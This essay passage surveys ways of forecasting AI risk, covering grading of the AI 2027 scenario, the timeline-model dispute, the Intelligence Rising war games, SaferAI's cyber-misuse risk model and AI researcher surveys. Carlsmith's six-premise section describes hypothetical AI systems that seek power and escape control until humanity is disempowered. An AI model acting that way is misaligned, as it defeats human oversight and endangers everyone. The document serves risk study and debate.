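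Writing a story one plausible step at a time tends to produce something close to the most likely path, which has too few disruptions to be realistic. The MIRI commentator compared this to the planning fallacy, in which people estimate how long a building project will take by imagining that nothing goes wrong. Adding a war or a scandal would make the story more realistic in general, but any particular one is unlikely. He therefore predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* and call it too fast, and he wished *AI 2027* had included that warning more prominently.

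### How the storyline has held up

So far, events have moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on time.

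A pace of 100% means that events happen as fast as in the story, and 50% means that they take twice as long. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the storyline came out and $500 billion in October 2025, a level that OpenBrain reached in June in the story. Growth that took two or three months in the story took about six months in reality, which is a pace of roughly 33% to 50%. The authors scored it at 44%.

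The overall figure depends on how the scores are combined. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the predictions concerned computing power, and most of those were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within categories first, so that computing power would not dominate, and this gave between 58% and 66%. This is reasonable, because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power will achieve.

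| Prediction | In the storyline | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Leading company can keep out top criminal hackers, mid-2026 | Yes | Probably not |

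The MIRI commentator had objected to the last three of these predictions in advance. He expected several companies to stay close together because researchers change jobs and talk at parties. He doubted that China would suddenly "wake up", since societies usually change their minds gradually, and he expected worse information security than the authors did. Critics of a storyline can disagree with one month of it and later find out who was right, which is much harder with a bare probability of doom.

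Other forecasters also overestimated AI's score on the coding test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best system reached 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. OpenAI has since said that faulty problems and leaked solutions make the test a poor measure of coding ability, so the overestimate may be due as much to flaws in the test as to the pace of AI progress.

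The authors raised their overall figure to about 75% in a July 2026 note. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, still their latest grading in early October. They found the early 2026 chapter, on coding automation, very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter more of a miss. Their largest error was about public opinion, because the survey they had chosen showed no rise in the importance people attach to AI. The new range isn't directly comparable with the old 65% because they had removed some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 coding score, one of the worst misses.

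The forecasters assigned all these grades themselves. They publish the predictions and scores in a spreadsheet so others can check them, but the most important measure is also the hardest to check. This is "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up a company's own AI research. The whole acceleration of 2027 depends on it, and nobody can observe it directly. Its pace score for 2025 was only 17%, which a post on the blog Second Thoughts took to mean that uplift was at 17% of the predicted level. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that their starting estimate had been too high. They lowered their estimate for early 2025 because of a controlled trial that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran after the storyline came out. In the trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as the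 original estimate for the start of the year. Kokotajlo said that uplift had grown about as fast as expected from a lower base. That is a reasonable defence of the trend, but a lower base still means that the story's later events should come later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo revise their forecasts by stretching the rest of the story to match the pace they have measured. The story places superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 33 months become 51, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. They then added about a year because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. By August, Kokotajlo thought 75% was about right. On its own, that pace would mean AI could take over coding in mid-2027, while a 60% pace would mean early 2028.

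Stretching the story this way assumes that its second half is as sound as its first. One reader of the Second Thoughts blog objected that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of an enormous jump after that. Forecasters who expect no jump would have predicted much the same for 2025. The blog's author agreed that the two views differ little until very capable AI arrives. Lifland thought evidence would distinguish them sooner, though it would need careful interpretation. Uplift is the obvious thing to measure, since the two views disagree about whether it will keep compounding.

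### The dispute over the timeline model

The most thorough criticism of the storyline came in June 2025, when a computational physicist published a long examination of the mathematics and code of the timeline model behind its dates. The model estimated when there would be a superhuman coder, an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods started from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete with an 80% success rate. That length was 15 minutes in early 2025, and the authors assumed it would double in 4.5 months.

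They gave a weight of about 40% to steady doubling and a similar weight to a faster curve, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last, as in the OECD's Progress Accelerates path. The second assumption has a strange consequence. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, and the total time for infinitely many of them is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

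On this curve, AI can complete tasks of any length within 45 months, whatever its starting point. Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks that take a person ten years. Getting there from 15-minute tasks takes about 16 doublings, roughly six years at a steady pace and three on this curve. If AI in 2025 could only do tasks that take a person 15 billionths of a second, it would need nearly twenty years of steady doubling to reach the threshold, but still under 45 months on this curve. When someone ran the model's simulation from that absurd starting point, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

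A curve that breaks down eventually can still be a fair approximation for a few years. The physicist objected that the authors had little evidence for this curve over any other accelerating one, and that they had entered the 10% with no range of uncertainty, even though the result depends heavily on it. He also found that one of their arguments for acceleration was actually evidence against it. They had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. If so, the older models existed long before their release dates, and the true rate of improvement was slower than those dates suggest.

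Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and a revised model put a range on the 10%, but he still disagreed about method. The authors also found a mistake in a graph they had shared. METR's measurements have since advanced at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve in that graph.

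The later record supports the critic's main point. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had written that relying on task lengths has "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear what length would be enough and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate. Lifland had never fully trusted the model. Its median forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

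The authors now prefer to extrapolate uplift in coding. In their simplest version, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI doubles engineers' speed today, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would mark an Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. To reach it, the speed-up minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives the spring of 2028. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible speed-up today, and starting from that value gives the spring of 2030.

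This version doesn't grow to infinity, and its assumptions are easier to see. However, its main input is less certain than the old version's, because much of the evidence comes from surveys in which staff at AI companies estimate their own productivity. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that task lengths, uplift and company revenue all led to similar dates. The same three people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they say they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views.

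### Role-playing exercises

The writer of a storyline decides what every character does, and can make a rival slow or a government obedient without realizing it. In role-playing exercises, which armies have long used, other people make those choices and try to win.

The best-documented role-playing exercise about AI is Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) report what the game's three facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree" that ends in AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. Teams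 make these choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using each team's budget and its scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power.

Most games turned into races. Companies assured governments that they cared about safety but often neglected it internally. Theft of models and research secrets was among the most common events and often caught the victims by surprise late in the game. Several teams frequently reached the final technology at about the same time, and a side about to lose sometimes attacked to stop the winner from using it. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to gain control of its chip factories, which slowed AI development but didn't stop it. Hasty agreements near the end usually failed because the teams had no time to build trust or arrange inspections.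 Games went better when states cooperated early or when the players paused before the last stage, though the facilitators thought such caution less realistic.

No single person planned these results, so some are surprising in a way that a written story could hardly be. The facilitators say they became much more worried about a war over AI, and came to accept a Chinese victory in the race as far better than a catastrophe, provided that a treaty protects other countries' autonomy. They also say many players came to see rapid change as possible and their own plans as fragile, though they base this on impressions, not a survey.

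The game's outcomes depend partly on its rules, so they don't show that China has a one-in-three chance of invading Taiwan over chips. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which partly explains why governments in the game react late and are overtaken. To shake up the players, the designers also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, and were dismayed when the faster pace proved more accurate. Facilitators decide what each action achieves, and in nearly every game a dice roll decides whether humanity survives, using assumed odds that the players never test.

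The players aren't a sample of the people who would make these decisions. In the preprint of the study, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report that at least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. That helps with realism, but most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America. They tended to portray China as more consistent and careful about AI risk than the United States, which is evidence of what such people believe about China. Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the games, and the three people who drew lessons from the games had also designed them.

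Repeating a game under the same rules would show more precisely how often each outcome occurs in the game, but not how likely it is in reality. Changing one rule at a time would be more useful. If wars became much rarer once the teams could inspect each other's data centres, that would be a reason to study inspections, though it wouldn't show how much they would help in practice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also like other researchers to develop their own games and compare results. If Chinese players also ended up fighting over chips under different rules and facilitators, it would be harder to attribute the pattern to the design of one game.

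## Probability estimates built from a chain of steps

A detailed storyline shows how one event might lead to another, but it doesn't give the probability of the ending. To estimate that, an analyst can write the catastrophe as a series of conditions that must all hold, estimate the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiply. For three conditions A, B and C, the rule is

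P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This rule is always true, so any error comes from the numbers people put into it or the routes to catastrophe they leave out. Engineers like the approach because they often know how frequently a pump or valve fails, even if no whole plant has ever failed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure this way.

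### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains a well-known estimate of this kind. Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely AI systems were to escape human control and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His argument is about what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability (they outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans) and strategic awareness (they understand what they could gain from having power over people).

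| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Chance, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
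| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for most of these numbers. He doubts the incentives a little because collections of specialised systems might do the same work without any overall planning. He gives 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems because he expects it to be very hard to build one that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it meets, and testing should reveal many problems. He also expects smaller incidents to warn people before the damage reaches $1 trillion, though the least cautious developers may carry on anyway. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale would still fall far short of humans losing power everywhere.

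Carlsmith rounded the product of his premise probabilities to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises in the note announcing the change. Faster AI progress alone would not explain the increase. If APS systems were certain to be possible by 2070, the product would rise only to 7.9%, and if the incentives to build them were also certain, it would reach 9.9%. Carlsmith had probably also become more worried about the later steps, or about routes to catastrophe outside the chain.

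Modest changes to the estimates can double the result. If the first five figures rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product is 10.4%, although no figure has moved by more than 12 percentage points. Larger disagreements about two premises have a much bigger effect. The next table varies the chance that safe systems are much harder to build and the chance that $1 trillion of damage grows into disempowerment, and holds the other four premises fixed.

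| Chance that safe systems are much harder to build | 20% chance that damage grows into disempowerment | 40% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 40% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| 80% | 5.1% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

Two people can agree on 5.1% for different reasons. One might think safe systems are probably easy to build but any serious failure would spread, while the other thinks failures are very likely but people would usually contain them. The first has good reason to spend money on preventing any failure, and the second on research into building safe systems. A single p(doom) would hide this disagreement. Carlsmith says his main aim was to make such disagreements easier to find, and he puts little weight on the total. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1%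 and 10% with his mood.

### Whether long chains make the answer too low

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used this forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people make an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages. There are good reasons to distrust Silver's method, although one surprising result can't show that 2% was the wrong forecast.

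People may fail to adjust the later probabilities enough. If Trump survived the early stages, that would be evidence that voters liked him more than Silver had thought, so his chances at the later stages should be higher. The same can happen with AI. Suppose that advanced AI is either hard or easy to control, with equal chances, and that a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Considered alone, each has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But the true chance that all three fail is

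0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%,

which is almost three times as high. Once one safeguard has failed, control is probably hard, so the chance that the next one fails rises to 82%, and the chance for the last rises to 89%. An analyst who used those figures would get the right answer from the chain. Carlsmith did try to adjust in this way, and says that he raised the chance of $1 trillion of damage a lot because of the premises before it. He accepts that he may not have adjusted enough.

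People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than 53% from six premises, however strong the evidence for each. Splitting an outcome into more steps tends to make it look less likely, whether the outcome is good or bad, so this method can make the risk look too high as well as too low. If a pessimist lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only 26%.

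Carlsmith replies that an argument with fewer steps may only hide the conditions it depends on. A person who forecasts an AI catastrophe directly is still assuming that someone builds a dangerous system, that it misbehaves and that nobody stops it in time. Leaving these conditions unstated doesn't make them more likely, and it makes them easier to forget. Carlsmith also rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and was trying to keep his figures consistent.

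The reply doesn't cover routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out. Catastrophe could happen even if one of Carlsmith's premises is false, for instance if someone builds an APS system out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to. He also excludes catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. If his six numbers are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the total risk from AI.

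Suppose there are three other routes to catastrophe, each with an invented probability of 3% and independent of the rest. The chance that at least one of the four routes leads to catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.051) × (1 − 0.03)³ = 13.4%.

This is slightly less than the sum of the four probabilities, 14.1%, because the sum counts futures with two of the catastrophes twice. In this example, the routes Carlsmith left out add more to the risk than the one he studied. If several routes share a step, such as the arrival of very capable AI, they are not independent, so the analyst has to estimate that step once and then combine the probabilities of the steps that follow.

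### From test scores to expected damage

Carlsmith supplied all six numbers himself. In a method from the research organisation SaferAI, a group of experts instead supplies each number, and their answers are linked to how well AI systems perform on standard tests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes the method.

The safety policies of AI companies mostly set limits on what a system can do, as measured by tests. A companion paper by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argues that a test score is only one input to a risk estimate, because the harm also depends on who uses the system, whom they attack and how good the defences are. US aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and his co-authors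 would like regulators to be able to set comparable limits for AI, such as a maximum expected damage per year.

Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the harm scenarios. The team combines types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks. It drops the unrealistic ones and keeps a few to represent the rest.
2. Draw the causal chain. For each scenario, the team needs the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage from a successful one.
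3. Set a baseline. The team uses past incidents to estimate these numbers for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose the tests. For each number, the team picks a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for AI systems, and ranks its tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask the experts. They estimate what each number would be if a particular task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
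6. Run the model. A computer combines the answers into a range of possible annual damage, with a probability for each part of the range.

The expected annual damage is roughly the product of the four numbers in the causal chain. As an invented example, suppose that 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000, for an expected damage of $10 million. If AI raises the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the success rate to 7%, and the damage per success to $220,000, the total more than doubles to about $22 million, although no single change is very large. The real increase could be larger because a higher success rate should attract more attackers, a link that Murray and colleagues do not yet model.

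The team collects the estimates using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of the Delphi method. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a probability that the true value falls within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and privately revise their answers, and the analysts combine the revised answers. Letting experts choose their own level of confidence is meant to make them less overconfident than asking everyone for, say, a 90% range.

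The computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each number from that expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats the process many times. It uses one expert at a time so that each calculation reflects a single person's view of the world. The ranges matter because multiplying best guesses can give a misleading average. For quantities such as damage, the team uses a curve whose average is one sixth of the lowest value, plus four times the best guess, plus the highest value. If the lowest value is $1 million, the best guess $2 million and the highest $21 million, the average is

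(1 + 4 × 2 + 21) / 6 = $5 million,

or two and a half times the best guess.

The team also has to decide how finely to divide the chain, which raises the multiple-stage objection again. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match to a test. But an expert who estimates the chance that attackers break into a network by any means allows for methods that the team hasn't thought of. If the team asks about three particular methods instead, the estimate leaves out all the others. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when they think listing methods would introduce more error than asking the broad question.

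### An application to cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed use of the method so far in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and compared the baseline with a world in which attackers could freely use the best AI systems of October 2025. They estimated that those systems could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

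Expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and higher still for a future AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. With the AI of 2025, the largest increase was in phishing by amateurs. Some increases came from more attacks, and others from attacks that were more successful or more damaging. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

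Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation is that AI tools can slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Part of the fall also came from how the team obtained its estimates. The baseline ranges had high upper ends, and the new ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical, which lowered the average. In the $5 million example, cutting the highest value from $21 million to $3 million lowers the average to $2 million, although the best guess stays the same. A regulator who saw only the final result might conclude that AI had made these attacks less dangerous.

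A language model produced the narrower ranges. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team invited took part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, with ranges and reasons. For the other scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

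The language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the language model's, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth. The language model sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI system, which makes little sense if that system can do everything the weaker one can. The human experts also made odd choices. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it.

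The tests are also a poor match for some of the harms. Cybench and BountyBench measure technical hacking skills, not the ability to deceive people, yet the largest increase was in phishing, which depends on deception. That result may still be correct, since AI can write convincing personal emails, but it is based more on general beliefs about AI than on the test scores.

The baselines are also uncertain, because criminals rarely report failed attacks, victims often keep successful ones secret, and published figures for the same statistic differ widely. To test whether expert review could catch mistakes, the SaferAI team gave one reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but this was a single trial.

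Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and describe the results as illustrations of what such models can do. They still think precise numbers are worth publishing, because other experts can then say which ones they dispute. Precise numbers can also be proved wrong, which is hard to do with a vague word like "significant". If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage barely changes, the team has good reason to revise the model.

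### Scenarios missing from the list

Cyberattacks are relatively easy to model because they happen constantly. SaferAI's team believes its method could also work for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but has tested it thoroughly only on cyberattacks. Even fewer experts understand both AI and biology than understand both AI and cybersecurity. Loss of control can't happen without AI, so a baseline without AI makes no sense for it. The team makes no claim about more diffuse harms, such as labour market disruption. The slow erosion of institutions would probably be just as hard to model.

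Its choice of scenarios also favours attacks that have happened before. An AI system that attacks self-driving cars on its own initiative, for example, would not resemble most past incidents. Risk analysts can allow for such gaps with a "leak" term, the probability that the harm occurs by a route the model doesn't include. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not listed every route.

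For rare catastrophes, the probability of routes the model omits could matter more than everything in the model. If the listed routes have a combined probability of 0.1% a year and the unlisted ones have a probability of 1%, the total is about 1.1%, and years of work on the listed routes would hardly improve the estimate. An analyst has very little evidence for choosing 1% for the unlisted routes over 0.01% or 5%.

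Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reach a similar view of the whole field. The methods used for nuclear plants depend on engineers identifying most kinds of failure in advance, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI system that people use in countless ways. They also report that well-calibrated numbers are difficult to get from experts and that there is no agreement on which available method is best. The lack of agreement is awkward for AI developers in Europe, because the EU's code of practice calls for them to use state-of-the-art methods without defining these. Three of the paper's authors also worked on SaferAI's method, so the paper does not independently confirm the problems, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Some critics go further and argue that no valid theory supports such models.

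One response is a framework, described by Jackson and colleagues, that places each risk in a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide which band each scenario belongs in, and the framework leaves out any scenario that nobody has thought of.

### Pricing imagined catastrophes

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Harvard, proposes a method of the same name for making the list of scenarios longer. One group writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who normally price risks, then estimates how likely each kind of event is and how much it would cost. Officials or company executives use the combined results to make decisions, and the process starts again with new stories.

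Carpenter and his co-authors divide catastrophes into those that have already happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on past events treats the other two kinds as having no risk. Each round of storytelling should move some events from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where underwriters can price them.

The US government already does something like this for terrorism. In 2024 its terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive bomb in Atlanta, including damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had ever happened, but insurers knew what they had insured in the area. The programme told them to assume that the bomb had exploded, so they did not have to estimate how likely it was. For AI catastrophes, underwriters would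 also have to estimate the probability, and they have no past claims to base it on.

The proposal borrows a standard model from insurance to combine the estimates. If N(t) catastrophes happen by time t, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are their costs, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

In the simplest model, catastrophes happen at random at a constant average rate, and their costs do not depend on when they happen. Suppose underwriters estimate that one kind of AI catastrophe happens on average once in 200 years and costs $100 billion, and that another happens once in 1,000 years and costs $2 trillion. With these invented figures, the expected loss is $0.5 billion a year from the smaller kind and $2 billion from the larger, or $2.5 billion in total. Over ten years, there is a 94% chance that neither happens and a 1% chance of at least one $2 trillion event. A government could easily afford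 $2.5 billion a year but might not be able to absorb a $2 trillion loss at once, so it needs to know the whole distribution of losses as well as the average.

Underwriters would have to price a broad class of events similar to each story, since the exact story will almost certainly not happen. They would also have to watch for overlaps. If two stories describe AI-assisted attacks that black out the same power grid, adding their probabilities could count many of the same futures twice.

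Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the storytellers and the underwriters independent. Tetlock's experiments support this, since specialists who imagined a future in detail came to think it more likely. But the underwriters still have to read the stories, which the proposal wants to be "thick", or rich in detail about causes and about what might have prevented the disaster. The detail could help underwriters notice that a frightening idea depends on several unlikely steps, as the proposal hopes, or it could make the idea more convincing than it should be. Researchers could test this by giving some underwriters a full story and others a short description of the same kind of event, then comparing their prices.

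## Expert surveys and Delphi panels

Someone has to supply the probabilities when analysts multiply the steps in a chain of events or estimate the expected cost of hypothetical catastrophes. Researchers can also ask hundreds or thousands of people directly for the probability of the final outcome. The result depends on whom they ask, how they word the question and how they combine the answers.

### Three ways of asking

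In a one-off survey, researchers question a large group once, and respondents don't see one another's answers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early example, in which the median respondent gave a one-in-two chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four editions, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI venues and reports the medians and means of their answers. It sends new invitations for each edition, and in 2023 it expanded from two venues to six, so changes in the results between editions could partly come from changes in who answered.

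A repeated panel avoids much of this problem by surveying the same people each time. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its early waves had 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panellists make their forecasts separately and explain their reasoning. The institute publishes the results, usually as medians, so panellists can read them before the next wave.

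In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its panel's first wave about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, and 8 means a technology as important as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The comparison excludes new recruits, so they can't explain the rise, but people who stay on a panel may differ from those who drop out.

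In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer the same questions again. They can learn from each other without deferring to the most senior person, and correct answers that came from misreading a definition. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) showed their experts charts of the group's ratings along with written comments. The later forms already contained each person's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

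In all three designs, someone has to turn many answers into one. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%, but the mean is 20%. If the most worried expert had said 10% instead of 90%, the mean would fall to 4% and the median would stay at 2%.

The mean and the median are both defensible. If one of the five answers is right and nobody knows which, the mean is the correct probability to use, because there is a one-in-five chance that the 90% answer is right. If that answer might be a mistake or a protest, the median is safer. A common compromise is to convert the answers to odds and take their geometric mean, which here gives about 7%.

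### How wording changes the answers

Every edition of the AI Impacts survey has asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median year given for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In the latest edition it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published those results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before the advances of the past two years.

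When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098, or 56 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues note that the 2023 edition also had a gap, of 69 years. They add that how a question about the same milestone is asked can shift the date by 10 to 15 years. For example, AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, and others for the chance by a given year.

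The questions about catastrophe have a similar problem. AI Impacts asks for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions: one with no further conditions, one with a limit of 100 years, and one covering only disasters that come from people's inability to control AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports medians of 5%, 5% and 10% for the 2023 edition. The general version already includes disasters caused by loss of control, so those disasters can't be more likely than the general outcome. Naming a cause seems to have raised the estimate, as it did for the forecasters who rated a diplomatic break as more likely when the scenario included an invasion that explained it.

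The answers were the same with and without a time limit, which is consistent if respondents expect any disaster to come within a century. But respondents may also write 5% for any danger that seems small but real. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that the answers are rough estimates and says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable.

In the 2024 edition, the median for the general version doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The doubling may reflect only a small change of opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median is 5%, and it jumps to 10% when a few more people raise their answers to 10%. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had already found that between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending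 on the question.

In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Portfolio points out that this is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about existing problems.

AI Impacts also asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Of the respondents, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Researchers may have changed their minds since 2024, but different samples and questions could also explain much of the difference.

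### LEAP's risk forecasts

The institute ran LEAP's ninth wave, on major risks, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In this wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters expected a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035.

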